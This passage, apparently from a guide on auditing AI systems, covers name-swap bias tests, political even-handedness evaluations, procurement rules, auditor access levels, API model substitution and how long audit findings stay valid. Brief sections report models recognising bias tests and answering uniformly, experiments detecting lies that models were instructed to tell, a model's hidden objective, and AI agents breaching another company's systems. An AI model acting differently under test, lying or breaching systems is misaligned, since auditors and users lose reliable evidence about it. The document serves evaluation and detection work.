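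Vohra and Ravikiran also found a false alarm in their own work. In one check, Black-named candidates appeared to score about 0.4 points lower on the five-point scale, but the check had accidentally paired the Black names with weaker applications. The difference vanished once both groups had the same applications, which a swap needs to isolate the effect of the name.

The models could also detect obvious bias tests. When four applications were identical except for the names, the models described the task as a fairness or bias test 89% of the time and gave all four candidates the same rank. When the applications also varied in quality, the models described it as a test only 2% of the time. Showing a model near-identical candidates side by side is therefore a poor way to look for bias.

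The newer results are reassuring about these models under plain instructions, but Vohra and Ravikiran used minimal prompts without the company details that made the gaps reappear in Karvonen and Marks's tests. An employer should run the swap with its own job descriptions and instructions, especially if it tells the system to be highly selective.

### Emergency patients with changed identities

The best-known clinical study that swaps patient labels is *Socio-Demographic Biases in Medical Decision-Making by Large Language Models*, a 2025 paper by Mahmud Omar and colleagues at Mount Sinai, a New York hospital system. They gave nine models 1,000 emergency department cases, each in 32 versions with the same clinical details but different patient labels, and collected more than 1.7 million outputs. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* reports that the models more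 often recommended urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health assessments when the patient was labelled as Black, homeless or LGBTQIA+. They recommended mental health assessments for LGBTQIA+ patients at roughly six to seven times the baseline rate. They also recommended advanced imaging more often for patients with high incomes.

A label such as "unhoused" adds a detail to the case, and any added detail might affect the answer. A neutral label of similar length would have been a useful control, but general sensitivity to wording seems unlikely to produce a sixfold difference in one recommendation. Omar and colleagues also reran 100 cases five times and, as Bellibatlu and colleagues report, found no significant difference between the runs. Individual decisions may still have changed from run to run, but that can't explain a large and consistent difference between groups.

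Newer systems have not clearly solved the problem. In *New Model, Old Risks?*, Omar, Agbareia and colleagues (2025) repeated the test on GPT-5 with 500 cases. They found no improvement over GPT-4o, and worse results on several measures. *Asymmetric sociodemographic disparity in evidence-grounded clinical AI* applies the same kind of test to OpenEvidence, a tool that tens of thousands of US doctors use every day. The tool's advice on triage, tests and treatment was consistent across 20 patient identities, but its advice on mental health screening varied sharply. A single average over all four decisions would have made that difference look much smaller.

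### Two children in one question

In *Same child, different risk*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked seven chatbots about childhood obesity. In most questions, they described two 10-year-olds who differed in one respect, such as race or family income, stated that "all other conditions are equal", and asked which child had the higher risk of obesity. They covered six topics, including diet and sleep, and asked each question three times. This produced 1,638 answers, including those to questions without a comparison.

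The table counts the chatbots' majority answers when both children also had a risk factor, such as too little sleep. Each comparison has 42 such answers, from seven chatbots on six topics.

| Comparison | Child more often given the higher risk | Majority answers |
|---|---|---|
| Low and high income | Low-income | 40 of 42 |
| White and Hispanic | Hispanic | 33 of 42 |
| White and Black | Black | 29 of 42 |

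ChatGPT, running GPT-5.3 Instant, was the only chatbot that always rated the Black and White children's risk as equal.

Wang and colleagues describe these patterns as demographic bias, but the study is not a true swap, because the question described both children at once and invited the chatbot to choose between them. In the United States, obesity is more common among Black and Hispanic children than among White children, so a chatbot may have been repeating a population statistic. That would still be a mistake if "all other conditions" includes diet, income and neighbourhood, because the statistic largely reflects differences in such conditions. But the results don't show that a chatbot would give a Black child's parents different advice from a White child's. To test that, Wang and colleagues would have had to describe one child at a time and compare the advice.

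The answers were also unstable. Adding the same risk factor to both children changed the majority answer in 32% of comparisons, and in 52% of those between urban and rural children. The study's summary attributes the urban–rural disagreement to the chatbots' origins, saying that Western ones chose the rural child and Chinese ones chose the urban child. The detailed results don't support this, since the Chinese chatbot Qwen chose the rural child on all six topics.

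### What a changed identity leaves out or brings along

A name that suggests race or gender may also suggest age, social class or country of birth. Vohra and Ravikiran acknowledge that their design could not separate class from race. If a screener scores "Darnell" lower than "Hunter", the cause may be race, class or both. Testers can reduce this problem by using many names for each group and matching them for age and class where possible. They should also check that the model infers the intended race and gender. When Gaebler and colleagues asked their models to state these for each fictional applicant, the answers matched the intended ones more than 90% of the time in most cases.

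Removing names from applications doesn't necessarily conceal race or gender. Karvonen and Marks removed the names from résumés and added membership of a college alumni network. Some models then favoured candidates linked to Howard University or Morehouse College, which are historically Black, over those linked to Georgetown or Emory. The colleges also differ in prestige, so race may not fully explain the preference. Gaebler and colleagues found that removing names and pronouns hardly changed the impact ratios among their real applicants, and that models could still infer race and gender from the remaining text.

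A system that ignores names will therefore pass a name-swap test even if it treats groups differently for other reasons. The housing assistant, for example, fails second-language writers because of how they write, so swapping the names on their letters would probably not reveal the problem, which the comparison of error rates found immediately.

In medicine, some differences in treatment are correct. A doctor may order a pregnancy test before scanning a 30-year-old woman but not a man of the same age, and a homeless patient may need a different plan for leaving hospital. Bellibatlu and colleagues recommend listing such differences in advance, stating which direction of difference would be medically defensible, and excluding them from claims of bias. If testers make the list after seeing the results, they may be tempted to excuse whatever they found.

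### Small groups and equally poor answers

Bias may affect only people who belong to two groups at once. If a screener favours Black women and marks down Black men by the same amount, a comparison of Black and White applicants could show no difference. But dividing people more finely leaves fewer in each group. Suppose the housing office sorts its 1,000 questions by two genders, three age bands, five ethnic groups and two levels of fluency. That makes 60 groups with about 17 questions each. An accuracy of 90% in one of those groups would have a margin of error of about 14 percentage points.

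Swapping identities helps because testers can try all 60 in every case. However, this would take 60,000 responses and create 1,770 pairs of groups to compare. At the 5% level, nearly 90 of those comparisons would look significant even if the assistant treated everyone identically. The office would do better to choose a few combinations in advance, based on complaints or known problems, and test those on many cases.

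A system can treat everyone equally and still serve them badly. For example, a screener that rejects every applicant has no parity gap. Identical answers may also suit some people better than others. Wang and colleagues asked the seven chatbots for advice about a child without mentioning the child's background, and checked whether any of the advice allowed for non-Western diets. Four chatbots, including ChatGPT and Gemini, never did so in 18 answers each. They could give every family the same meal plan and pass a swap test, but the plan would be less useful to families that don't eat a Western diet.

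## Measuring political slant

Caseworkers can agree on whether a household qualifies for rent support, but many political questions, such as whether the city should cap rents, have no agreed reference answer, so testers can't measure slant by counting mistakes. Instead, they ask a system to help opposing sides and compare the responses. This resembles a counterfactual swap, except that testers change what the user wants to argue rather than who the user is. The two responses should differ, so testers have to judge whether both sides got equally good help.

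### Grading a pair of opposed requests

Suppose the housing office asks its assistant for two short speeches, one for a city cap on rent increases and one against it. The first speech is 300 words and includes two statistics and a story about a tenant. The second is 120 words and has no statistics. It opens with a warning that experts disagree, and follows each point with the tenants' reply.

In Anthropic's *Political Even-handedness Evaluation*, a model grader reads both responses in such a pair and decides whether the first is better (A), the second is better (B), or they are similarly helpful (C). The pair counts as even-handed if the grader gives C a probability above 50%. The grader also rates each response from 1 to 5 for how much it hedges or acknowledges opposing views, and for how far it refuses the request. A 4 or 5 counts as a "yes".

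| Measure | For a rent cap | Against a rent cap | Result for the pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even-handedness | Graded together | Graded together | A 75%, B 5%, C 20%: not even-handed |
| Acknowledges opposing views | 1 | 4 | One response of two |
| Refuses | 1 | 1 | Neither |

Someone who saw only the second speech might think it reasonably balanced. The slant shows only when the two speeches are compared, because the other side's speech has no caveats.

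The office needs all three measures. If the assistant refused both requests, the grader could call its equally unhelpful responses even-handed. The measure of opposing views can't reveal slant by itself either, because its average would be the same if all the caveats had gone to the other side.

The even-handedness score also doesn't show which side a system favors. If a system scores 94% on 1,350 pairs, 81 pairs are uneven. If 41 of those favored one side and 40 the other, that would suggest erratic quality, while a split of 75 to 6 would suggest slant. Testers should publish the split along with the score.

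### The OpenAI and Anthropic tests

OpenAI published a test of political slant, *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025), in October, and Anthropic published its own, *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025), within five weeks, in November. Anthropic's test automated the manual paired tests that the company had reported since February 2025. Fortune (2025) noted that Anthropic released it as the Trump administration was stepping up its campaign against "woke AI".

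| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | About 500, on 100 topics | 1,350 pairs, on 150 topics |
| Variation | Five political slants per topic, from "liberal charged" to "conservative charged" | Nine types of task, including essays, stories and jokes |
| Grader | GPT-5 thinking | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
| Main score | Bias from 0 to 1, lower is better | Share of pairs that are even-handed |
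| Models tested | Four of its own | Two of its own and four from other companies |

OpenAI's grader scores responses for five faults instead of choosing between two sides: dismissing the user's viewpoint, amplifying the user's slant, stating political opinions as the model's own, covering only one side, and refusing without a valid reason. The worst-case scores for two older models, o3 and GPT-4o, were 0.138 and 0.107. The GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than the earlier ones. Even the reference responses OpenAI wrote as examples of objectivity scored above zero.

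Emotionally charged prompts produced the most bias, and charged liberal prompts had a larger effect than charged conservative ones. This difference could come partly from how provocative each prompt is, because the paired prompts are not exactly equivalent. One charged liberal prompt about the US border mentions children dying, while its conservative counterpart describes an invasion and calls for the military.

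OpenAI also applied its grading to a sample of real conversations and estimated that less than 0.01% of ChatGPT's responses showed signs of political bias. That is a share of all responses, including those about recipes and computer code. If 1% of responses concerned politics, up to 1% of those could have shown bias.

Anthropic's even-handedness scores for six models, all now old, were 97% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 96% for Grok 4, 95% for Claude Opus 4.1, 94% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 89% for GPT-5 and 66% for Llama 4 Maverick. Opus 4.1 had the highest share of responses acknowledging opposing views, at 46%, and Llama 4 had the highest refusal rate, at 9%.

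Anthropic ran Claude with the instructions it uses on its own website, including one to be even-handed, but ran GPT-5 and Gemini without any instructions. The difference may have helped Claude, though Gemini still came first. A housing office that builds an assistant on Claude with its own instructions could get a different result.

Each company tested its own models against its own idea of good behaviour, which it also uses in training. A good score therefore shows that the training worked as the company intended, but it might not satisfy someone with a different idea of neutrality.

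### Changing the grader and repeating the test

Anthropic had GPT-5 regrade responses to 250 prompts, and it agreed with the original grader on even-handedness 92% of the time. Human graders in a similar exercise agreed 85% of the time. Most pairs of responses were even-handed, so much of this agreement could be chance. Two graders who each passed 90% of pairs at random would agree on 82% of them. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was a moderate 0.55.

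The two graders' scores for the six models had a correlation of 0.86, so the broad pattern held, but the top four models were within 3 points of each other, too close for this check to rank them. The graders, Claude and GPT-5, disagreed most over Llama 4. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one response merely remarked that the issue was complex, or in which one side got a clearly more persuasive argument. Claude failed such pairs, so the graders were in effect applying different definitions of even-handedness.

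*Clash of Languages* (Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues, 2026), a larger outside study, applied Anthropic's style of grading to 12,318 pairs of responses from 11 models in 16 languages. The share of pairs rated even-handed ranged from 85.9% to 97.2% across three graders from different developers. That gap of more than 11 points is wider than the 8 points between first and fifth place in Anthropic's results, so a buyer shouldn't compare scores from different graders.

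The graders agreed on which topics were least even-handed. With the main grader, between 60% and 75% of pairs were even-handed on gender, immigration and climate change, compared with more than 82% on each of the other 11 topics. The imbalances it found favoured the "pro" side 11.5 times as often as the "con" side. "Pro" meant supporting phrases such as "gender policies" or "environmental policies", so it does not correspond neatly to left or right. The researchers hand-checked only a sample of the pairs on which the graders disagreed.

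Amayuelas and colleagues also had each model write passages for a position, against it and neutral on it, then measured where the neutral passages fell between the other two. The language of the prompt explained about five times as much of the systematic variation as the choice of model. An English-only test would miss this effect, although some of it may come from the particular translations. Of the total variation, 88% was between differently worded prompts on the same topic, in the same language and to the same model, so a single slanted answer is weak evidence about a model.

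Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, tested newer models with a different kind of pair. They made the same request about two subjects they considered political counterparts, such as socialism and capitalism. One model, for example, listed ten faults when asked to criticise Christianity, but when asked to criticise Islam, it declined to make a "blanket attack" and offered to discuss specific doctrines.

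They scored how similar the tone and framing were within each pair, and separately scored how helpful the responses were. Both scores are necessary because a model can look balanced by hedging everything, or look helpful by adopting the user's slant.

| Model | Similar tone and framing | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 47.4% | 87.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40.5% | 72.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 38.0% | 76.3% |
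| Grok 4.3 | 25.2% | 71.5% |

These figures are far lower than Anthropic's, but they come from a stricter test that checks for 38 rhetorical techniques. The models' ranking stayed the same when Phan and colleagues changed the grader. Their "Helpfulness Consistency" score averages single responses, so a model that fully helped one side and refused the other would get the same score as one that half-helped both. The choice of counterparts is also debatable, since two religions or two presidents may differ in ways that justify different criticism.

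*Poli-Bias* (2026) avoids some of that difficulty by swapping the countries in legally equivalent international conflicts. It reports that Qwen3.5-122B rejected the scenario's premise for only one of the two countries in 22.3% of pairs, compared with at most 2.8% for models outside the Qwen3.5 family.

### Why questionnaires can mislead

An older way to measure slant is to give a model a political questionnaire. The best known is the Political Compass, which turns agreement or disagreement with short statements into a position on two scales, left to right and libertarian to authoritarian. It takes little effort to run and produces a result people can easily picture.

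Few users ask a chatbot to agree or disagree with a slogan, though. The housing assistant might choose "disagree" when forced to respond to "Rent control does more harm than good", yet explain both sides fairly when a resident asks about rent control. Another assistant might score exactly in the middle on the questionnaire and still write much better speeches for tenants than for landlords. The questionnaire would overstate the first assistant's slant in actual use and understate the second's.

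The result also depends on how testers give the questionnaire. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) tried 300 combinations of language, instructions, answer format and other settings on eight Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 models. Most of the models leaned left and libertarian on average, but the wording of the instructions, the language and the answer format all significantly affected a model's position, so a result from just one combination is weak evidence about the model.

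Even when a model's position on the political compass is stable, testers have to interpret it. A commenter in *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, asks whether a model in the exact middle would be neutral or biased towards centrism. Questionnaires may still reveal tendencies that appear in some conversations, but testers need to examine conversations to confirm this.

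### Three meanings of neutrality

Disputes about slant are partly disputes about what counts as a neutral answer. Stray (2025), in *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI*, argues that the need for a clear and consistent definition is urgent. There are at least three candidate definitions, and the same answer can count as neutral under one and slanted under another.

Suppose a user asks a chatbot whether people are causing climate change. The chatbot answers that they are, mainly by burning fossil fuels, and adds that some people blame natural cycles but the evidence doesn't support that view. Suppose also that 60% of the public blames human activity, 30% blames nature and 10% is unsure.

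| Neutrality means | Verdict on the answer |
|---|---|
| Treating the sides equally | Fails, because it gives one side a sentence and then dismisses it |
| Matching public opinion | Fails, because a view held by 30% of people gets almost no weight |
| Following the evidence | Passes, because it reports what the evidence shows |

An answer that gave each explanation equal space and respect would pass the first standard and fail the other two.

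Equal treatment leaves users to make up their own minds, and testers can apply it without deciding who is right. But they still have to decide which sides to include, and equal space can make a false claim look credible. If the standard is instead to match public opinion, testers can check answers against surveys. OpinionQA, for example, compares the opinions expressed in models' answers with those of 60 US demographic groups. But opinion differs between countries and changes over time, so testers have to choose which public to match. A popular belief can also be false.

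A model that follows the evidence protects users from popular mistakes, but evidence can't settle questions of value, and people who distrust the experts will see the model's answers as slanted. In a study that Harrison (2025) describes for Stanford's business school, both Republicans and Democrats perceived a left-leaning slant in popular models. Their agreement makes the perception harder to dismiss as partisan, but it doesn't show which of the three standards the models broke.

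Both companies mix the definitions. Anthropic wants Claude to be factually accurate, and to represent multiple perspectives where there is no empirical or moral consensus. OpenAI penalises one-sided coverage only where "multiple, legitimate viewpoints exist". This is sensible, but people can still disagree about which viewpoints are legitimate. A paired test may also penalise a model for following the evidence, because an honest case for a false claim will have less support than the case against it. This may explain part of the low score for climate change in Amayuelas and colleagues' study, but probably not all of it, since the prompts concerned environmental policies, which people can oppose without denying the science.

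Testers can reduce the conflict by separating factual questions from questions of value. How rent caps affect the number of homes built is a factual question, so the housing office could grade its assistant's answers against the research. How to weigh the interests of current tenants against those of future ones is a question of value, so the office could compare how well the assistant helps each side.

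### What US agencies ask of suppliers

In a December 2025 memo, Vought told US federal agencies to write principles of truth-seeking and ideological neutrality into new contracts for language models. Under the neutrality principle, models must not "manipulate responses in favor of ideological dogmas", and developers must not intentionally build in partisan judgments unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

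Agencies must request at least four things from a supplier:

- an acceptable use policy
- a model, system or data card
- guidance for users
- a way for users to report answers that break the principles

None of these has to include a test of political slant. An agency that wants more assurance may also ask for the model's standing instructions and for the methods and results of bias tests, such as paired political prompts. The memo sets no pass mark and gives no guidance for cases where the two principles conflict. It exempts national security systems but encourages agencies to apply the principles to them. It expires in December 2027 unless the budget office extends it.

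Agencies have applied the memo differently. The Energy Department's contract clause of May 2026, which implements Vought's memo, requires suppliers to test for bias, using prompt pairs "where feasible", and to re-verify compliance every year. The department can withhold payment if a supplier fails to fix a violation. The clause also forbids systems from systematically disfavouring any viewpoint by default. Read literally, this rule could make the climate answer above a violation, even though the clause's other principle calls for factual answers. In October 2026, the Pentagon issued templates for telling suppliers which documents to provide. *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) reports that Pentagon units may adapt the wording to the risk of each purchase.

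The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys on behalf of many agencies, chose looser terms. In August, EPIC (2026), a privacy group, joined three other organisations in urging GSA to remove the "unbiased AI" requirements, which they called ill-defined. GSA's final clause took effect on October 19, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*. The clause drops the ban on partisan judgments and asks for "reasonable efforts" to make models answer factually (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*).

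Hickok (2026), in *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps*, objects that the White House memo lets suppliers evaluate themselves. An earlier procurement memo required independent evaluation, but this one does not mention it. User complaints also usually go to the supplier, which has a reason to play them down. GSA's clause partly answers the first objection by letting the government run its own automated tests for bias and "unsolicited ideological content", but it does not require agencies to do so.

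## What auditors can learn at different levels of access

An auditor can compare two model-written speeches about rent caps just by sending the requests and reading the replies. The auditor may need to look inside the model or read the developer's records to find out why one speech is worse. Developers usually decide how much access auditors get, which limits what an audit can establish.

### From replies to training records

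Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) distinguish four kinds of access in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*. White-box access includes everything in the two rows above it in the table. An auditor can have outside-the-box access with or without the others.

| Access | What the auditor gets | A question it can settle | A question it can't settle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Inputs and outputs | Does the housing assistant make more mistakes with second-language writers? | Does the model or a filter cause those mistakes? |
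| Grey-box | Some internal information, such as the probability of each possible next word | Does changing an applicant's name make a "yes" less likely? | Did the training data cause the difference? |
| White-box | The model's weights (the numbers set in training) and activations (the numbers it computes while answering) | Can a given detection method read a user's politics from the activations? | How often do real residents get wrong answers? |
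| Outside-the-box | Training data, documents, logs and staff | Were the test questions in the training data? | How would the system answer a question nobody has asked it? |

Access to a model's output probabilities can greatly reduce the number of runs an auditor needs. Suppose changing the name on an application lowers the probability of a "yes" from 80% to 72%. An auditor who sees only the answers would have to run each version about 870 times to measure that difference with a margin of error of 4 percentage points. An auditor who sees the probabilities needs only one run of each version. One run is enough only if the model answers immediately, because a model that reasons first may reach a different probability each time.

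Casper and colleagues illustrate white-box access with sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. For example, an auditor might want to check whether a model answers conservatives and liberals differently. With black-box access, the auditor can compare answers across many conversations, but might miss differences that would appear in others. With white-box access, the auditor can also test whether a classifier can identify the user's politics from the model's activations. If it can't, that would be stronger evidence that the model doesn't adapt its answers to the user's politics. If it can, that would be weaker evidence that the model does, since the activations can contain information about the user's politics that doesn't affect the answer.

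Auditors can use records outside the model to find out where a problem came from. If they learn that a developer trained its model on ratings from an unrepresentative group of people, for example, they know which biases to look for. They may be able to tell from internal test results whether the developer published only its best score, and they can see in logs what users actually ask. Public chat data can partly substitute for the logs. Different organizations may hold these records, and Diakopoulos points out that auditors may need access from both the company that developed the model and the one that deploys it. In the housing example, the supplier has the training data, and the office has the assistant's instructions and the residents' letters.

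### The argument for more than black-box access

Casper and colleagues argue that black-box tests can show that a failure exists but can't rule one out, because nobody can try every possible input. A developer that knows the test questions can also fix the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying fault. Asking the model to explain its answers doesn't reliably expose the underlying fault, because the explanations often don't match how it reached those answers. Casper and colleagues also warn that a weak audit can do harm by giving the public false confidence in a system.

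Much of their evidence concerns deliberate attacks. With white-box access, an auditor can calculate which changes to an input are most likely to make the model fail. The results are sometimes strings of nonsense that no person would think to try. These attacks are valuable for finding the worst a model can do, but much less useful for estimating how often the housing assistant will misinform residents, who don't write such messages.

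*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* argues that every auditor should have at least black-box access. If an auditor asks a question and gets a wrong answer, the system is clearly responsible, whereas a fault in the training data might not affect the answers. Auditors can also reuse a black-box test when the developer changes its training methods. But Cen and Alur accept that such tests can't reveal what the developers intended or whether they followed good practice, so the two papers disagree less than their titles suggest.

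Auditors also need time. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) treats access to the model, information about it and time as three separate things a developer can grant. It notes that two outside evaluators, Apollo Research and the UK's AISI, had less than a week to test Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. An auditor may learn less from four days of full access than from a month of black-box access.

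### Trading access for queries and computing power

Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, measured how much access is worth compared with two other resources, the number of queries an auditor can make and the auditor's computing capacity. They built "probes", small neural networks that do the auditor's job, and followed the same procedure for each of three tasks:

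1. They chose something to detect or estimate, and a measure of how well the probe did it.
2. They gave the probe a certain level of access, number of queries and size, with its size standing for computing capacity.
3. They trained it on examples with known answers and tested it on new ones.
4. They repeated this for every combination of the three resources, trying various training settings.
5. They drew curves through the combinations that gave equally good results, like contour lines on a map.

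The curves show whether one resource can replace another. If a probe with little access and many queries does as well as one with full access and few queries, an auditor who is refused full access can ask for more queries instead.

| Task | Systems audited | What helped most |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate a fairness gap | 1,650 small classifiers | Queries and computing |
| Detect substituted answers | 1,500 small classifiers | Access |
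| Detect lies | Four language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters | Access to one internal layer |

In the fairness task, the probe estimated the demographic parity gap between two groups from 4 to 100 queries and the classifier's responses. With moderately large probes, more queries reduced the average error by 4 to 10 percentage points. Larger probes reduced it by 2 to 10 points, and more access by only 1 to 3. The small gain from access makes sense because the gap is a difference between average outputs, which a black-box auditor can already see.

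The result for computing is less general because some of the smallest probes had layers only one or two neurons wide, so they were bound to do badly with large inputs. A real auditor could also estimate the gap by subtracting one group's average from the other's, which takes very little computing.

In the second task, a dishonest developer sometimes reported the classifier's response to a different input from the one the auditor had sent. Goyal and colleagues measured success by AUROC, the probability that the probe gives a randomly chosen dishonest response a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen honest one. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and perfect detection gives 1. A probe given only the classifier's yes-or-no predictions had an AUROC of about 0.50, regardless of its size or the number of queries. Access to the raw score behind each prediction raised the AUROC by 0.08 on average,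 and access to the internal layers raised it by about another 0.11.

No number of queries could make up for the missing access here, because a substituted "yes" looks exactly like an honest one. But even full access raised the average only to about 0.69, so access was necessary but not a reliable safeguard. Detection is also harder when the substitutes are more plausible. When they were less carefully matched in another version of the test, the raw score was enough for near-perfect detection.

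Goyal and colleagues trained the classifiers in these two tasks on synthetic data, and each had only five inputs and three small internal layers, so we can infer little about large language models from the sizes of the effects. A chatbot's reply also contains far more information than a yes or no, so a reply to the wrong question might be easy to spot. The reason for the fairness result should still hold for larger systems, because a gap in outcomes is a property of the outputs, whatever system produces them.

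The third task used real language models. A user asked whether a statement was true or false, and hidden instructions told the model either to answer truthfully or to deceive. A reply counted as a lie if the model had been told to deceive and gave a wrong answer to a question it otherwise answered correctly. The probe's input included the question and the reply but not the instructions.

| What the probe had | AUROC |
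|---|---|
| 3,000 transcripts, no internal layers | 0.90 |
| 100 transcripts, one internal layer | 0.92 |
| 3,000 transcripts, one internal layer | 0.98 |

Access to one internal layer therefore helped slightly more than having 30 times as many transcripts. Each further layer added 0.01 or less on average, and a probe 25 times larger added at most 0.035 when it had 3,000 transcripts. Full access added 0.21 over the reply text alone for Mistral but only 0.08 for Gemma, whose lies were easier to spot from the text.

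The probes did much worse on new kinds of lies, such as denying knowledge of an answer after the user had stated a harmful purpose. With the most data and full access, the average score was 0.99 on the kind of lie used in training and 0.67 on the others. More training data often made the results on new lies slightly worse, and more access did the same for one kind of lie. The probes had probably learned to recognise signs of an instruction to deceive, which the new lies often lacked. An auditor who reported only the 0.99 would greatly overstate how well the method works. Like the replay test's graders for dishonesty, a lie detector misses honest mistakes, so it can't replace an accuracy test.

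Casper and colleagues and Goyal and colleagues agree that auditors can't answer every question from a model's outputs alone. They differ on how much each further level of access adds. Goyal and colleagues found diminishing returns, but they gave their probes only output scores and activations. They didn't test retraining the model, attacking it or reading the developer's documents, which are central to Casper and colleagues' argument. Goyal and colleagues also cite an experiment in which a team with a model's weights and training data discovered its hidden objective, while a team limited to black-box access did not. It therefore makes sense to choose the access to fit the question, and to state in the audit report what access the auditor had.

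### The case against wide access

Developers' main objection is that access could expose trade secrets. Even output probabilities carry this risk, because researchers have used them to work out details of a model's size and design. Auditors who work for several developers might also pass on what they learn from one to another, even without meaning to. Casper and colleagues reply that employees may be a greater risk, because developers regularly recruit from their competitors.

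Security is a stronger objection to some kinds of access than to others. An auditor who can retrain a model or study its safety filters may learn how to get around those filters, and a leak could help criminals. Privacy matters most for logs and training data. The housing office's letters contain residents' incomes and family details, and a resident who asked about rent support didn't agree to let an auditor read them. Wider access also takes up the developer's staff time.

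Safeguards can reduce these risks. The developer can let auditors run their analyses on its own servers without copying the model, or give them a mock version for developing tests, which the developer then runs on the real model. Auditors can also work in a secure room at the developer's offices, as nuclear inspectors do on site, and sign contracts that forbid disclosure. But Casper and colleagues acknowledge that some combinations of internal information would let an auditor reconstruct parts of the model, and that designing an interface both flexible and secure is still a research problem.

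Charnock and colleagues suggest matching auditors' access to the stakes. They think black-box access might be enough for a minor update, while white-box access suits a model that is much more capable than its predecessor. They were writing about dangerous capabilities, but the principle also applies to accuracy and bias. The housing office can compare error rates between groups of residents without the model's weights, so its supplier could reasonably refuse to share them. The supplier would have a weaker case for refusing to say which filters the assistant uses.

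Developers can also grant a lot of one kind of access and very little of another. In 2026, after OpenAI's agents breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, three outside researchers spent six days investigating at OpenAI's offices. Goyal and colleagues report that the researchers had to keep to seven agreed questions and couldn't query the main model involved.

### Checking that users get the audited version

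A developer may give auditors a version of the model without its usual filters. This helps them learn what the model can do, but it doesn't show what users receive. Suppose an auditor tests the housing assistant's model directly and finds no difference in its answers to fluent and second-language writers. If the live assistant has a filter that rejects messages with many spelling mistakes, second-language writers may still get worse service. The auditor should record the model version, instructions, filters and settings, then put some of the same questions to the public assistant from an ordinary account.

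Comparing accuracy may not be enough to detect that a provider is using a different model. If a provider sends 10% of requests to a cheaper model that gets 72% of questions right instead of 92%, overall accuracy falls only to 90%. An auditor comparing two sets of 1,000 answers could easily miss that 2-point drop, because the margin of error would be about 2.5 points.

Researchers have developed more sensitive tests that look for statistical patterns in the text. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) presents a test that needs only one response per question, and tries it on compressed, retrained and fully replaced models. But honest providers also run the same model in different ways. *API-TAIL* (2026) tries to allow for this by looking for responses that would be unusual for the advertised model under any legitimate settings. An audit of 200 requests costs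 less than $0.16 in provider charges and takes a few minutes of computing.

These tests can miss a substitution. In *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026), the test flagged a complete change of model 78% of the time, compared with 8% for a small change to a setting that controls how varied the responses are. A match also doesn't show that the instructions and filters were the same. To check those, the auditor needs the deployer's records or a comparison with the public assistant.

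If a developer knows which requests come from an auditor, it could treat them differently. The auditor then has good evidence about the replies it received, but not about the replies other people get. Using ordinary accounts also helps with this, because the developer can't easily tell the auditor's questions from a resident's.

### When a finding expires

An audit finding describes a system on a particular date. *Auditing a Moving Target* (Facchini, 2026) tested how long such findings last by repeating the same bias audit over 13 months, using 248,400 requests. Models from five providers read a startup's pitch and decided whether to invest and how much. In the comparisons over time, the pitch stayed the same while the founder's name and university varied.

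Facchini audited four models in September 2025. A year later, Google and Mistral had retired theirs, and a hosting company had withdrawn DeepSeek's from the service that Facchini used. Only OpenAI's GPT-4.1 was still available under the same dated name. On average, it offered founders from elite universities about €17,000 more than others in 2025 and about €13,000 more in 2026. A joint test of nine effects, including gender and origin, found a change too large to attribute to chance. But after accounting for the small number of founder names, Facchini could not clearly identify which effects had changed. The cause is also unknown, and the 2025 responses contain no record of which model produced them.

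The preference for elite universities persisted in all 16 runs of the original pitch, across every provider, but its size and form changed. Facchini doesn't claim that the preference is unfair. DeepSeek's older model funded elite founders 7 percentage points more often than others, and its successor funded them 33 points more often. Among founders who got funding, the gap in the amount shrank from about €30,000 to €9,000. An auditor who rechecked only the amounts would have concluded that the bias had fallen, even though elite founders' advantage in getting funded at all had grown.

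New York City lets employers rely on a bias audit of a hiring tool for up to a year. The providers' notice periods that Facchini found were all shorter, ranging from none to six months. In the two cases where Facchini could compare policy with practice, OpenAI and Mistral gave three months' notice instead of six. None of the contracts guaranteed that a model would stay the same. Some changes are also easy to miss. From October 8, 2026, Google answered requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash with Gemini 3.8 Flash, and announced this in its changelog but not in the model's responses.

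Facchini recommends choosing a fixed model version where possible, recording which version answers each request, and repeating the audit when the provider announces a change. Recording the version isn't always enough, because Claude Fable 5.1's preference for elite founders rose from about €37,000 to €71,000 in five weeks while the reported version stayed the same. With only one repeat, Facchini couldn't tell whether the model had changed or its results normally vary that much.

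The housing office could deal with this by rerunning 200 fixed questions every week and after every announced change. Suppose that after an update, 14 answers go from right to wrong and 4 from wrong to right. Accuracy has fallen by only 5 points, but McNemar's test, the paired test used earlier for CVs, gives (14 − 4)² / 18, or about 5.6. This is above the threshold of 3.84, so the office should repeat the full audit. Weekly testing will produce some false alarms, so the office should rerun the questions before acting on one result.

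The office should also save the exact wording of its questions and its grading rules, since a change to either could look like a change in the model. Charnock and colleagues recommend that outside evaluators keep access to the old version after an update. Without that access, an auditor who gets a different result can't check whether the original finding was wrong or the system has changed.

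## Who chooses, pays and qualifies the auditor

An auditor with enough access to find a serious fault may still be reluctant to report it. The company that built the system usually chooses the auditor, agrees the scope, pays the fee and decides how much to publish. It can use any of these powers to get a more favourable result.

### How independence can fail

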